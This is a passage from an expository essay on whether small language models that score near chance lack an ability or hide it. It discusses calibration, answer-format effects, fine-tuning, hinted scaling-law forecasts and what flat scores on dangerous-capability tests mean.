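The comparison with GPT-3 is not entirely fair, because SetFit may have benefited from seeing more labels. Fine-tuning can use all fifty labelled texts, while GPT-3's prompts for the long tasks held between 5 and 25 shortened ones. GPT-3 could read roughly 475 words of the document it had to classify, while Tunstall and colleagues normally cut texts to 256 tokens, or about 180 words, so reading length does not explain SetFit's win.

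These results are strong evidence that classifying impact statements and reading levels does not require a model of GPT-3's size. At most, size was necessary for doing those tasks from a prompt. Wei and colleagues' criterion for emergence still holds because it concerns prompted tasks, but a flat line on their kind of graph doesn't mean that small models cannot do the task. Scale may matter more for the safety task, although T-Few's lead there could also come from T0's earlier training. The results on the review task are still inconclusive.

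Edwards and Camacho-Collados (2024), in *Language Models for Text Classification*, also found that small fine-tuned models can beat larger prompted ones on 16 datasets. But the small models had between 517 and 143,614 training texts, while the prompted models had at most one example per class, so the comparison does not show which approach is better with fifty labeled texts.

### One model size, at chance and above it

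The seven smaller GPT-3 models scored near chance, about 33%, on ANLI, a sentence-pair test. ANLI can also be used to compare versions of a single model, which holds size fixed. T0's developers started from T5, an 11-billion-parameter model, and excluded every dataset of ANLI's type from its extra training. The table compares three stages of this model with two sizes of GPT-3.

| ANLI round | T5, prompted with examples | T0, no examples | T-Few | GPT-3 (13B), prompted | GPT-3 (175B), prompted |
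|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3 | 44.7 | 59.3 | 33.3 | 36.8 |
| 2 | 32.7 | 39.4 | 49.8 | 32.6 | 34.0 |
| 3 | 34.1 | 42.4 | 44.8 | 34.5 | 40.2 |

With examples in the prompt, T5 scored near chance, as did the GPT-3 model of similar size. After training on other tasks, T5 scored above chance without training on any ANLI examples. After further training on a few dozen ANLI examples, it scored well above the largest GPT-3 in the first two rounds. Its lead in the third round is less certain because its score varied by several points with the choice of training examples and prompt. Even a 3-billion-parameter version of T0 reached 40.8 in the third round with the same kind of multipliers, about the same as the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

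About half of the average improvement from T5 to T-Few came from training on other tasks. The model size at which ANLI scores rise above chance therefore depends heavily on what else the model was trained on.

### Dividing out label bias

Unlike fine-tuning, which changes what a model computes, calibration changes only how testers read the model's output. It targets label bias, a model's constant preference for one label.

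Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, estimate this preference by giving the model a text with no content. They keep the instructions and examples in the prompt but replace the text to be classified with "N/A". An unbiased model would give every label the same probability. They then divide each label's probability for a real text by its probability for the empty one:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \frac{p(y \mid \text{prompt}, x)}{p(y \mid \text{prompt}, \text{N/A})}.$$

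In one sentiment prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a .618 probability of being positive. Suppose it gives a film review .60 for "positive" and .40 for "negative". Without calibration, the answer is "positive". Calibration divides each probability by the corresponding one for "N/A", which gives $.60/.618 \approx 0.97$ and $.40/.382 \approx 1.05$, so the answer becomes "negative". In practice, Zhao and colleagues average the probabilities over three content-free inputs.

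They traced the bias to GPT-3's tendency to favour labels that are common in the prompt, labels near the prompt's end and words that are common in ordinary text. When three positive reviews came first and one negative review came last, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 called nearly 90% of new reviews negative. With two examples, reversing their order changed its accuracy from 88.5% to 51.3%. A tester who used only the second order would have concluded that the model was guessing.

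The table gives average accuracy with eight examples in the prompt, before and after calibration.

| Dataset | Classes | GPT-3 (2.7B), before | After | GPT-3 (175B), before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment of film reviews) | 2 | 54.0 | 82.0 | 95.6 | 95.3 |
| AGNews (news topics) | 4 | 50.8 | 72.7 | 79.1 | 84.3 |
| TREC (types of question) | 6 | 29.3 | 44.3 | 45.6 | 66.9 |
| DBPedia (encyclopedia topics) | 14 | 72.6 | 74.8 | 82.3 | 86.9 |
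| CB (does a claim follow from a text?) | 3 | 43.9 | 53.0 | 59.6 | 65.0 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 2 | 49.2 | 54.8 | 66.2 | 65.5 |

On SST-2, calibration raised the small model from near chance to 82% and cut the gap between the two sizes from about 42 points to 13, so roughly two thirds of what looked like an effect of scale was label bias. On TREC and DBPedia, however, the larger model gained more, and the gap widened. On RTE the small model stayed close to chance after calibration.

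Calibration can only shift the balance between labels. On AGNews, Zhao and colleagues' method did almost as well as the best possible set of multipliers, which they found using labelled data, so better estimates of the bias would have gained little. Calibration also cannot help when a model cannot rank the texts at all. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) gives an example from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages. A model with 135 million parameters had an AUC of .52, where chance is .5, so no correction for bias could make it accurate. Llama-3.2-1B had an AUC of .77 on the same questions.

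The content-free input can also mislead. If the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and both are "N/A", the model may reasonably answer that the second follows from the first. *Batch Calibration* (2023) reports that correcting for this answer creates a new bias on such tasks instead of removing one. A content-free input can also miss a bias that depends on the kind of text. "N/A" would probably not have revealed GPT-J's bias towards "hate", which Fei and colleagues saw only with words from tweets. A thousand-word document could likewise produce a bias that a very short input does not reveal.

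Rare classes also cause difficulty, because calibration aims for a model with no initial preference among the classes. On RAFT's review task, where about 97% of papers fail, such a model could accept far too many. Calibration suits OneStopEnglish better because its three levels are equally common. GPT-2 probably favoured one level there, and calibration would show whether that preference hid any ability to tell the levels apart.

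### Asking for a letter or scoring the answer

A multiple-choice score can also depend heavily on whether testers ask for an option's letter or score the answer text. *Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 22 models with 0.6 to 24 billion parameters. The table shows accuracy for two sizes of Llama 3.2 with ten worked examples in the prompt.

| Test | Guessing | 1B, letter | 1B, answer text | 3B, letter | 3B, answer text |
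|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 25 | 25.7 | 63.4 | 39.3 | 73.8 |
| PIQA (practical tasks) | 50 | 50.8 | 76.3 | 74.5 | 79.1 |
| WinoGrande (whom or what a sentence means) | 50 | 49.9 | 58.6 | 52.1 | 67.0 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 25 | 37.9 | 70.0 | 85.2 | 73.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 32.3 | 38.0 | 57.6 | 43.3 |

When PIQA is scored by answer letter, accuracy rises 24 points from chance between 1 and 3 billion parameters, which suggests that an ability appears between those sizes. When the same models are scored by answer text on the same questions, the smaller one already reaches 76% and the larger one scores only 3 points higher. On ARC-Easy, the same change in scoring shrinks the difference between the two sizes from 47 points to 3.

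Small models can sometimes use letters. Without any examples, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 67.4% on ARC-Easy by letter and 55.0% by answer text, though adding examples lowered its letter score. Across all 22 models, Lee and colleagues found that letters work better for questions that require comparing the options, such as "which of the following", while scoring the text works better when the answer continues a passage. They argue that the second format resembles training, in which models predict how a text goes on.

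A high score for answer text can also overstate a model's ability. Some wrong endings in HellaSwag are clumsy English, so a model may reject them without following the story. Lee and colleagues note that models sometimes score well even when testers remove part or all of the question.

A letter score sometimes measures little more than a preference for one position. Abbas and colleagues tested eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. In one test, the models chose between a correct answer and an invented one. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% when the correct answer always came first and 0.5% when it always came second. Scoring the answer text instead of the letter gave 47.6%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, so it revealed no hidden ability on this test.

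On ARC-Easy, three of their models fell to chance when they had to choose a letter. Size does not determine which small models can use the lettered format, since one of the three was TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion parameters, while a Qwen model with half a billion did better when choosing a letter than when choosing by answer text.

Some developers now score each model both on answer text and on answer letters, then keep the better result. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) does this, following the OLMES standard of Gu and colleagues. This is fairer to small models, but a graph of such scores may compare small models tested on answer text with large ones tested on letters.

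### Giving every model the same practice

Models also differ in how much they were trained on the kind of question a test contains. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, examined 56 models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Many developers now include instructions and question-answer pairs in pretraining, or choose training text by how much it improves benchmark scores. This is legitimate and differs from training on the test questions themselves.

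To compare models released before and after November 2023, they fitted accuracy $A$ to

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r,$$

where $C$ is training computation, $r$ is the accuracy from guessing, and $c_e$ marks the point at which scores begin to rise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. It came to 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, the set of maths word problems.

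They then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material, which for MMLU was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. Before this fine-tuning, every Pythia model had scored near chance on MMLU. Afterwards, the Pythia models' scores rose with computation along much the same line as those of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5.

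The point at which scores leave chance also moved. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues measured it on MMLU for the older models as practice progressed:

| Practice questions seen | Computation at which scores leave chance (FLOPs) | Fit of a straight line against log computation ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 × 10²² | .63 |
| 6,400 | 5.6 × 10²¹ | .80 |
| 16,000 | 1.1 × 10²¹ | .91 |
| 64,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁰ | .95 |

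The threshold fell by a factor of about 23, from roughly the scale of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to that of one with 410 million. The metric was accuracy throughout, so a more lenient metric does not explain the drop. Using the Brier score without practice did not remove the bend, as Du and colleagues also found.

Du and colleagues' models with 6 billion parameters scored at chance on MMLU when trained on up to 250 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token, training on 250 billion tokens takes about $9 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, just below the starting point in the table. Models trained with far less computation scored above chance after 64,000 practice questions. The loss threshold of 2.2 that Du and colleagues identified may therefore mark where models learn to handle MMLU's format from ordinary text, rather than where they acquire the knowledge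 it tests.

Results from scoring the answer text support this reading. With that method and no practice, older models did about as well on MMLU as newer ones at equal computation. The older models apparently had the knowledge but were worse at choosing letters. Rewriting HellaSwag as lettered questions increased the newer models' advantage from almost zero to 11 points.

Fine-tuning did not remove the floor, however. The fitted curve is still flat below $5.6 \times 10^{20}$ FLOPs. The fine-tuning also used 64,000 questions, more than a thousand times the number of labels in a RAFT task. The experiment shows that a threshold can depend strongly on fine-tuning, but not that a few dozen labels would move it.

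### Did fine-tuning teach the task or reveal the ability?

A defender of sudden emergence can object that a fine-tuned model is no longer the same model. If training on labeled examples takes a model from chance to 60%, it may have learned the task from them, in which case the original model lacked the ability.

The objection is weak for calibration. Zhao and colleagues' method doesn't change the model's weights or use extra labels. With two classes, it only moves the cut-off between them. This doesn't change how the model ranks reviews from negative to positive, so the small GPT-3 must already have ranked the SST-2 reviews fairly well when it scored 54%.

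Fine-tuning on RAFT is harder to judge, because a model can clearly learn something from fifty labels, as AdaBoost did from word counts on OneStopEnglish. Anything a fine-tuned model achieves beyond AdaBoost on the same labels probably comes from earlier training. On impact statements, SetFit beat AdaBoost by .246, so most of its score above chance probably came from prior knowledge of language. On OneStopEnglish, it led by only .046, which is hardly more than sampling error, so it may have learned most of what it needed from the labels. T-Few led AdaBoost by about .2 on both tasks and by .18 on the safety task, although part of its prior knowledge came from T0's training on other labelled tasks and not from raw text.

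On HellaSwag, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters scored 25.1% when answering by letter with no worked examples and 40.5% with one. Ten examples brought no further gain. One example cannot teach a model how everyday events unfold, so it must have shown the model what kind of answer to give. The 1-billion-parameter version stayed at chance even with ten examples, although scoring its answer text instead of its letter showed that it could often identify the right ending.

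The practice experiment needed thousands of examples, which suggests that the models were learning something, but the answer-text scores suggest that they already had the knowledge. Both can be true if training taught the older models how to answer lettered questions, which allowed their existing knowledge to show in their scores.

The number of weights that have to change is weaker evidence. On the 3-billion-parameter version of T0, training roughly half a million multipliers gave slightly better results than retraining every weight. This fits the idea that T-Few mostly strengthens or weakens signals the model already computes. But the result could also be explained by memorisation, which is easier when every weight is retrained on a few dozen examples.

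Researchers can look for the ability more directly in a model's internal states. They freeze the weights, record the vectors the model computes for each document and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from those vectors. If a probe on a small model identifies reading levels about as well as one on a large model, the small model has the information but fails to turn it into an answer.

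A probe learns from labels too, so it needs controls. Researchers should train the same probe on word counts and on the vectors of a network with random weights, and credit the model only with performance above those baselines. For OneStopEnglish, they should also keep all three versions of each article together in either the training set or the test set, because the probe could otherwise exploit the similarity between versions.

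SetFit's second step is a probe of this kind, but it comes after the first step has changed the network. Tunstall and colleagues report that the first step improves results significantly over using the original vectors, so a simple classifier could not have achieved all of SetFit's performance from those vectors alone. But a failed probe would not show that the information was absent, because it might be present in a form that a simple classifier cannot use.

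## Forecasting large models from small ones that score near chance

If a small model at chance already has part of an ability, measuring that part should help predict how well larger models will do. Wei accepted this as a fair test in his reply to Schaeffer and colleagues, but he had not yet seen a measure that passed it. The usual method, fitting a curve to the accuracy of small models and extending it, fails when they all score about zero, because a curve that stays flat and one that rises sharply at the next size fit those scores equally well.

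*Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) is the most successful attempt to get round this problem. It gave models part of the solution, so that even small ones scored above zero, and used those scores to predict how larger models would do without help.

### Giving small models part of the solution

In this method, a hint is part of a worked solution included in the prompt, and the hint level $H$ sets how much of the solution the model sees. At $H = 0$ the model faces the original question, which gets easier as $H$ grows. Truncation shows only the beginning of the solution, so $H = 0.3$ reveals the first 30%. Masking replaces a randomly chosen fraction $1-H$ of the solution's words with a placeholder. In both versions, the researchers removed the final answer so that the model couldn't copy it.

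Logit mixing uses a stronger model as a teacher. Both models give every possible next token a raw score $z$, and the tester adds the two scores before choosing a token:

$$s_H = z_{\text{model}} + H\, z_{\text{teacher}}.$$

The teacher has a worked solution in its own prompt, and its influence grows with $H$.

The main test used Delphi, an open series of models trained with one recipe and twelve amounts of computation, from $3 \times 10^{18}$ to $10^{23}$ FLOPs. On GSM8K, the set of maths word problems, every model trained with less than $10^{22}$ FLOPs solved 0.5 to 2% of the problems without hints, while the largest model, with 25 billion parameters, solved 25.9%. When shown half the words of a solution, every model trained with at least $9 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs solved more than 7%. Accuracy rose smoothly as the models saw more of the solution, and larger models generally still outscored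 smaller ones.

Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one formula to all these scores:

$$\text{accuracy}(C,H) = \max\!\big(F,\; L + (A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $C$ is the logarithm (base 10) of training computation, $F$ is the floor, and $L$ and $A$ are the lower and upper ends of an S-shaped curve. Help and computation are interchangeable in the formula, since raising $H$ by 1 has the same effect as raising $C$ by $\beta_2/\beta_1$, which means multiplying computation by $10^{\beta_2/\beta_1}$.

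The next table shows how this makes a forecast possible. It uses the invented values $\beta_1 = 2$, $\beta_2 = 8$ and $\beta_3 = -47$, and a curve that runs from 0 to 100%.

| Training computation (FLOPs) | No hint | $H = 0.5$ | $H = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 0.01% | 0.7% | 27% |
| 10²⁰ | 0.1% | 4.7% | 73% |
| 10²¹ | 0.7% | 27% | 95% |
| 10²³ | 27% | 95% | >99% |

On a test of a few hundred questions, the first three scores without hints would all look like zero. The same three models' scores with hints show how fast accuracy grows with computation, and that half a hint has the same effect as a hundredfold increase in computation. Those two facts are enough to fill in the bottom left cell.

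### How good the forecasts were

With logit mixing, the researchers could fit the formula to just the three smallest Delphi models and extend it to one trained with 5,600 times as much computation as any of them. They forecast the largest model's score from nine different sets of smaller models. The error averaged 3.3 percentage points and never exceeded 6.6. The forecast from models trained with up to $10^{20}$ FLOPs, a thousandth of the largest model's computation, was within 3 points of the actual score of 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models up to $10^{22}$ FLOPs only reduced the error to 12 points.

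Logit mixing requires a teacher that splits text into the same tokens as the model under test, and many model families have no such teacher. Truncation and masking need only worked solutions, so the researchers also used them on several families of Qwen and Gemma models. They tested the models on AIME, a US mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The average of the forecasts from the two kinds of hint was more accurate than the ordinary curve in 17 of 19 comparisons. In one comparison, an ordinary curve fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted that the largest would solve nearly every AIME problem, but it solved only 12%. The hinted forecast was off by 3 percentage points. Across all families and tests, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

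These results are good evidence that models with almost identical scores near zero can differ in ways that matter for larger models. A separate experiment supports this. It used 4,096 attempts per problem to establish the true order of seven models that solve between 0.06% and 0.81% of AIME problems. One attempt per problem with a hint recovered that order about as well as five attempts without hints.

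The forecasts were not fully blind, though, because the researchers chose the shape of their formula after looking at hinted scores for whole model families, including the large models they later forecast. Gwern Branwen's objection about hindsight therefore still partly holds until someone uses the same formula to forecast a model that doesn't exist yet. The accuracy also depended on averaging several training runs at each size. With only the original run at most sizes, the average error for Delphi rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. On Delphi, truncation and masking were each far off when the target had more than ten times the computation of the fitted models. One forecast was too low and the other too high, so their average did well partly because the errors cancelled.

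Forecasting accuracy through the loss worked much less well on the same models. The researchers predicted the largest Delphi model's loss on the text of worked solutions, then converted that loss to accuracy. When they fitted both steps only to small models, the forecast accuracy was close to zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Data from stronger outside models fixed the conversion to accuracy but not the loss prediction. The largest model was on a steep part of the curve relating loss to accuracy, where a small error in predicted loss becomes a large error in accuracy. Lourie and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments showed how much tuning small models need, also warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors even after thorough tuning.

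### Could hints work for sorting documents?

Van Adrichem and colleagues did not test classification. They even removed multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions from HLE, so a model could seldom succeed by guessing. But they did show what a useful hint must do. Suppose the hint simply gives away the right answer with probability $H$. If a model's accuracy without hints is $a$, its hinted accuracy is

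$$H + (1-H)\,a.$$

Two models with the same $a$ then get the same hinted score, even if they differ in other ways. The researchers prove that no hint of this kind can improve a forecast, because the hinted scores add no information to the unhinted ones. A useful hint has to give different scores to models that score the same without it.

For documents, revealing the label some of the time would therefore be useless, and an explanation of the label would often reveal it. A better hint would make the document easier to classify without revealing the label, and its form would depend on the task.

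On RAFT's impact statements, a tester could delete a growing share of the sentences irrelevant to the label, until only the decisive one is left. This would show whether small models fail because they can't find that sentence or because they can't judge it. For the systematic review, the tester could list criteria the paper meets as a hint, but must not name any it fails, since one failure settles the label. On OneStopEnglish, the tester could show the same article at another reading level, with its label. That rules out one of the three levels, so the accuracy expected from guessing would rise from 33% to 50%, and the tester would have to subtract this gain from the model's.

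The formula can handle a guessing floor of 50%, but a hinted score is informative only if it is clearly above that floor, and with 150 impact statements the margin of error is about 8 points. A hint might also change a model's bias towards one label without improving its ability to distinguish the classes. Measuring AUC instead of accuracy would remove the effect of a constant bias. With these precautions, the method looks feasible for impact statements and perhaps for screening, if people mark the decisive sentences or the criteria in every test document.

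### Fine-tuning as a way to see ahead

Labelled examples can play a similar role to hints. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) try to predict at what point a family of models will start to beat chance when prompted, using only models that don't. They rely on the fact that fine-tuned models start to beat chance at an earlier stage than prompted ones, and that more training examples move this point earlier still.

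They measured a model's stage by its pretraining loss, as Du and colleagues did in their work on loss thresholds. If $\ell$ is the loss, performance follows

$$\text{performance} = A\,\max(E-\ell,\,0) + B,$$

so it stays at $B$ until the loss falls below $E$ and then rises in a straight line. The turning point depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$E(D) = k\,(\log D)^{\alpha} + c.$$

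The researchers fine-tuned saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted both formulas together. They then reduced $D$ to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gave a forecast of the point at which prompted models will start to score above chance. They checked this forecast against versions of the model with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

On all four tests, the forecast was within 0.1 of the true turning point, measured in units of loss, but the method could only forecast a short way ahead. On MMLU and GSM8K, it succeeded using models trained with about a quarter of the computation needed to reach the turning point. On CoLA, where the model must judge whether a sentence is grammatical, it needed models with almost half. CoLA is the only plain text-classification task of the four, and its inputs are single sentences.

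Snell and colleagues used their method to forecast when LLaMA 2 would begin to succeed on a hard programming test that even the 70-billion-parameter version almost always failed. They predicted that this would happen at about 325 billion parameters, where the loss would be only 0.15 lower than at 70 billion. An error of 0.1 in loss would change the predicted size by a factor of two or three. Nobody has been able to check the forecast because Meta never trained a larger LLaMA 2.

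The method is hard to use with fifty labels because the forecast depends on comparing several sizes of training set, and the smallest useful sets often contained a few hundred examples. Snell and colleagues say they cannot tell whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches it, but this matters less for forecasting as long as the turning point moves in a regular way.

### Predicting the rest of a training run

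Two other methods predict the outcome of a model's training from the early part of that training. This is easier than forecasting from smaller models, since the data come from the model itself.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* measures how a model predicts each next token in a solution written by an expert or a strong model. The measurements include how often the solution's token is among the model's top five guesses and how uncertain the model is. Combining ten such measurements with eight ways of weighting the tokens gives 80 possible metrics. These metrics can improve while accuracy stays flat, because a model that cannot solve a problem may still predict steps in the solution.

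The researchers tried this on OLMo-3-7B. From copies saved during the first 80,000 training steps, they predicted its accuracy after 1.4 million steps on ten multiple-choice tests. Forecasts from the new metrics were off by 2.4 points on average, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from the number of training steps. But the new metrics gave the best forecast on only five of the ten tests, and on one of the others their forecast was off by 6.9 points while the forecast from training steps was almost exact. The researchers have not tried tests with long inputs or checked whether the same curves hold from one model size to another.

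Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network, NeuNeu, on the training curves of 144 published runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion parameters. Given the first 20% of a new run, NeuNeu predicts accuracy during the remaining 80%. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 points, against 3.56 for logistic curves fitted separately to each task, even though the logistic curves had the advantage of using the model's true later loss. NeuNeu also worked on models of up to 12 billion parameters and on tasks not in its training data.

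About 90% of the improvement came from the history of accuracy scores, and only 10% from a detailed record of how well the model predicted individual tokens. NeuNeu therefore mostly recognises the shapes of curves, and its results give little support to the idea that token probabilities contain a strong early signal.

A low average error is also easier to achieve when scores hardly change. On MMLU, predicting the average accuracy from other runs, without looking at the new model, gave an error of only 3.9 points. Of the ten main tests, NeuNeu did worst on BoolQ, where a model reads a short passage and answers yes or no. NeuNeu's error there was 5.3 points, not much better than the 7.0 from using the average. On HellaSwag, by contrast, it cut the error from 6.6 points to 0.5. Of the ten tests, BoolQ is also the most similar to document classification, so NeuNeu's overall error probably understates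 its error on that kind of task.

### Learning from many public models

Another approach uses published scores and trains nothing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, points out that a benchmark's ceiling hides differences between models just as its floor does. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way round both limits that combines the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and assume that

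$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big).$$

Suppose two models have capabilities of 1 and 2, and every benchmark has a slope of 4. On a benchmark of difficulty 4, both models score less than 0.1%. On a benchmark of difficulty 1.5, they score 12% and 88%. The easier benchmark shows the difference in capability, and the formula then predicts how much more capable a model must become to succeed on the harder one.

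With this method, score floors make it hard to estimate a benchmark's difficulty instead of a model's ability. If nearly every model fails a test, many levels of difficulty fit the results equally well. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest tests for this reason. They also use one number to describe a model's ability, though they acknowledge that it can't do so fully. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Predictions from a single number could also be poor for long-text classification, since the model with the best result on OneStopEnglish in HELM was GPT-J, one of the smallest of the 30 models.

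In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used thousands of public models to estimate how well the best models with a given amount of pretraining computation can do after further training. They estimated a "capability boundary", the score that 98% of models at each level of computation fall below. They tested the boundary by fitting it to one period's models and measuring what share of the next period's models scored below it. That share differed from 98% by an average of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored computation.

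This check covered only amounts of computation already seen, so it is a forecast across time and not across scale. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated boundary on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models, which date from 2022 to 2026. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15% to 52%. An observer of the early models could have concluded that 13 billion parameters was far too few for that kind of mathematics, but better training removed most of this apparent limit without any increase in size.

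The methods differ too much in what they need and what they predict to be ranked by the errors in the table below.

| Method | What it needs | How far ahead | Reported error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints with a teacher, from van Adrichem and colleagues | Several small models and worked solutions | Up to 5,600 times the computation | 3.3 points on average, for one target model |
| Fine-tuning, from Snell and colleagues | Saved copies of a small model and hundreds of labels or more | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation | Less than 0.1 in the loss at which scores leave chance |
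| *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* | Early copies of the same model and expert solutions | About 18 times the training steps | 2.4 points |
| NeuNeu, from Hu and colleagues | The first fifth of the run and many earlier runs | Up to 5 times the training so far | 2.0 points |
| Capability boundaries, from Zhang and colleagues | Thousands of public models | The next period, at familiar amounts of computation | 2.2 points in the share of models under the boundary |
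| Stitched benchmarks, from Ho and colleagues | Scores on many benchmarks | Three years, to October 2028 | Not yet known |

Only the first two were designed for the situation at the centre of this debate, in which every available model scores near chance.

### How often tasks scale predictably

The successes above could give too favourable a picture, because researchers tend to choose tasks on which a method might work. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined an earlier collection of 46 tasks and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably.

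Their criterion was whether a task's scores lie close to a straight line once the loss has been transformed, for example by

$$y = a\,e^{c x} + b,$$

where $y$ is the score and $x$ is the model's loss on text kept out of its training. They sorted the tasks by the appearance of these graphs and give no numerical cut-off. The other 28 tasks fell into five groups. On some, scores got worse as models improved, or changed direction along the way. Others were too noisy or had no trend, and the rest stayed flat before rising steeply, which the researchers call breakthrough scaling.

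The 39% figure is therefore only the share of tasks that fit one simple shape, and other methods might forecast some of the rest. The formula used with hints, for instance, is an S-shaped curve, which would count as breakthrough scaling here. A good fit also doesn't guarantee a good forecast. In the OLMo-3-7B experiment, the curve based on loss fitted the early HellaSwag scores closely but missed the final one by about 9 points.

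The same task can also change groups when the set-up changes. Lourie and colleagues compared two research projects that had tested similar models on ten of the same tasks. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, one project's scores changed direction as models improved, while the other's followed a clean line. The projects had used different prompts and numbers of answer options. On BoolQ, a trend appeared only in the project whose models covered a wider range of losses, because the other project's range was too narrow to show it.

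A forecast made with one prompt may be of very little use for predicting scores with another. This is a serious problem for anyone applying a published forecast to RAFT's tasks, where GPT-3's scores depended heavily on the examples in its prompt.

### Flat scores on tests for dangerous abilities

Developers test models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or write malicious software. Wei and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues disagree about why scores jump, but both raised the concern that larger models could acquire dangerous abilities without warning. A small model's near-zero score on such a test may therefore be less reassuring than it looks.

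Near-chance scores from small models are weak evidence of how the next, larger model will score, whether abilities emerge suddenly or gradually. They don't show at what size a sudden jump would come, and gradual growth hidden below the score floor may become visible in the next model. Snell and colleagues argue that policymakers need time to prepare for dangerous abilities, but their own method can predict when an ability will emerge only up to about four times the computation ahead. They contrast this with OpenAI's reported forecasts across a thousandfold increase in computation, for tasks on which small models already had some success, and say that high-stakes cases may require forecasts that reach as far.

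A score near zero can also understate what the current model can do, because a short test can miss rare successes. If each attempt at a dangerous task has a 1% chance of success, someone who can make 300 attempts and recognise a success has a 95% chance of getting at least one. Repeated sampling, as in PassUntil, can detect such low rates, but it is expensive when each attempt is long. Van Adrichem and colleagues estimate that one attempt at the UK AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack costs $3,000 to $5,000 with a leading model, so 300 attempts would cost $0.9 million to $1.5 million.

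Hints could make such tests cheaper. They might also make them more realistic, because a person with some expertise can supply part of a solution, as a hint does. In the invented table above, the model with $10^{21}$ FLOPs solves 0.7% of problems alone and 27% with half a hint. A test without hints would measure the danger from a novice who leaves everything to the model, but not the danger from a more skilled user. Van Adrichem and colleagues have not tried hints on safety tests, but they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it.

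Anyone who can download a model's weights can fine-tune it, so a developer who reports only prompted scores may understate how well others could get the model to perform.

A low score is much better evidence of safety when the model also fails when given most of a solution and after fine-tuning on similar tasks. But to give such hints, testers would have to write correct solutions to dangerous problems and keep them secret, and fine-tuning a model to test for dangerous abilities may give it those abilities.
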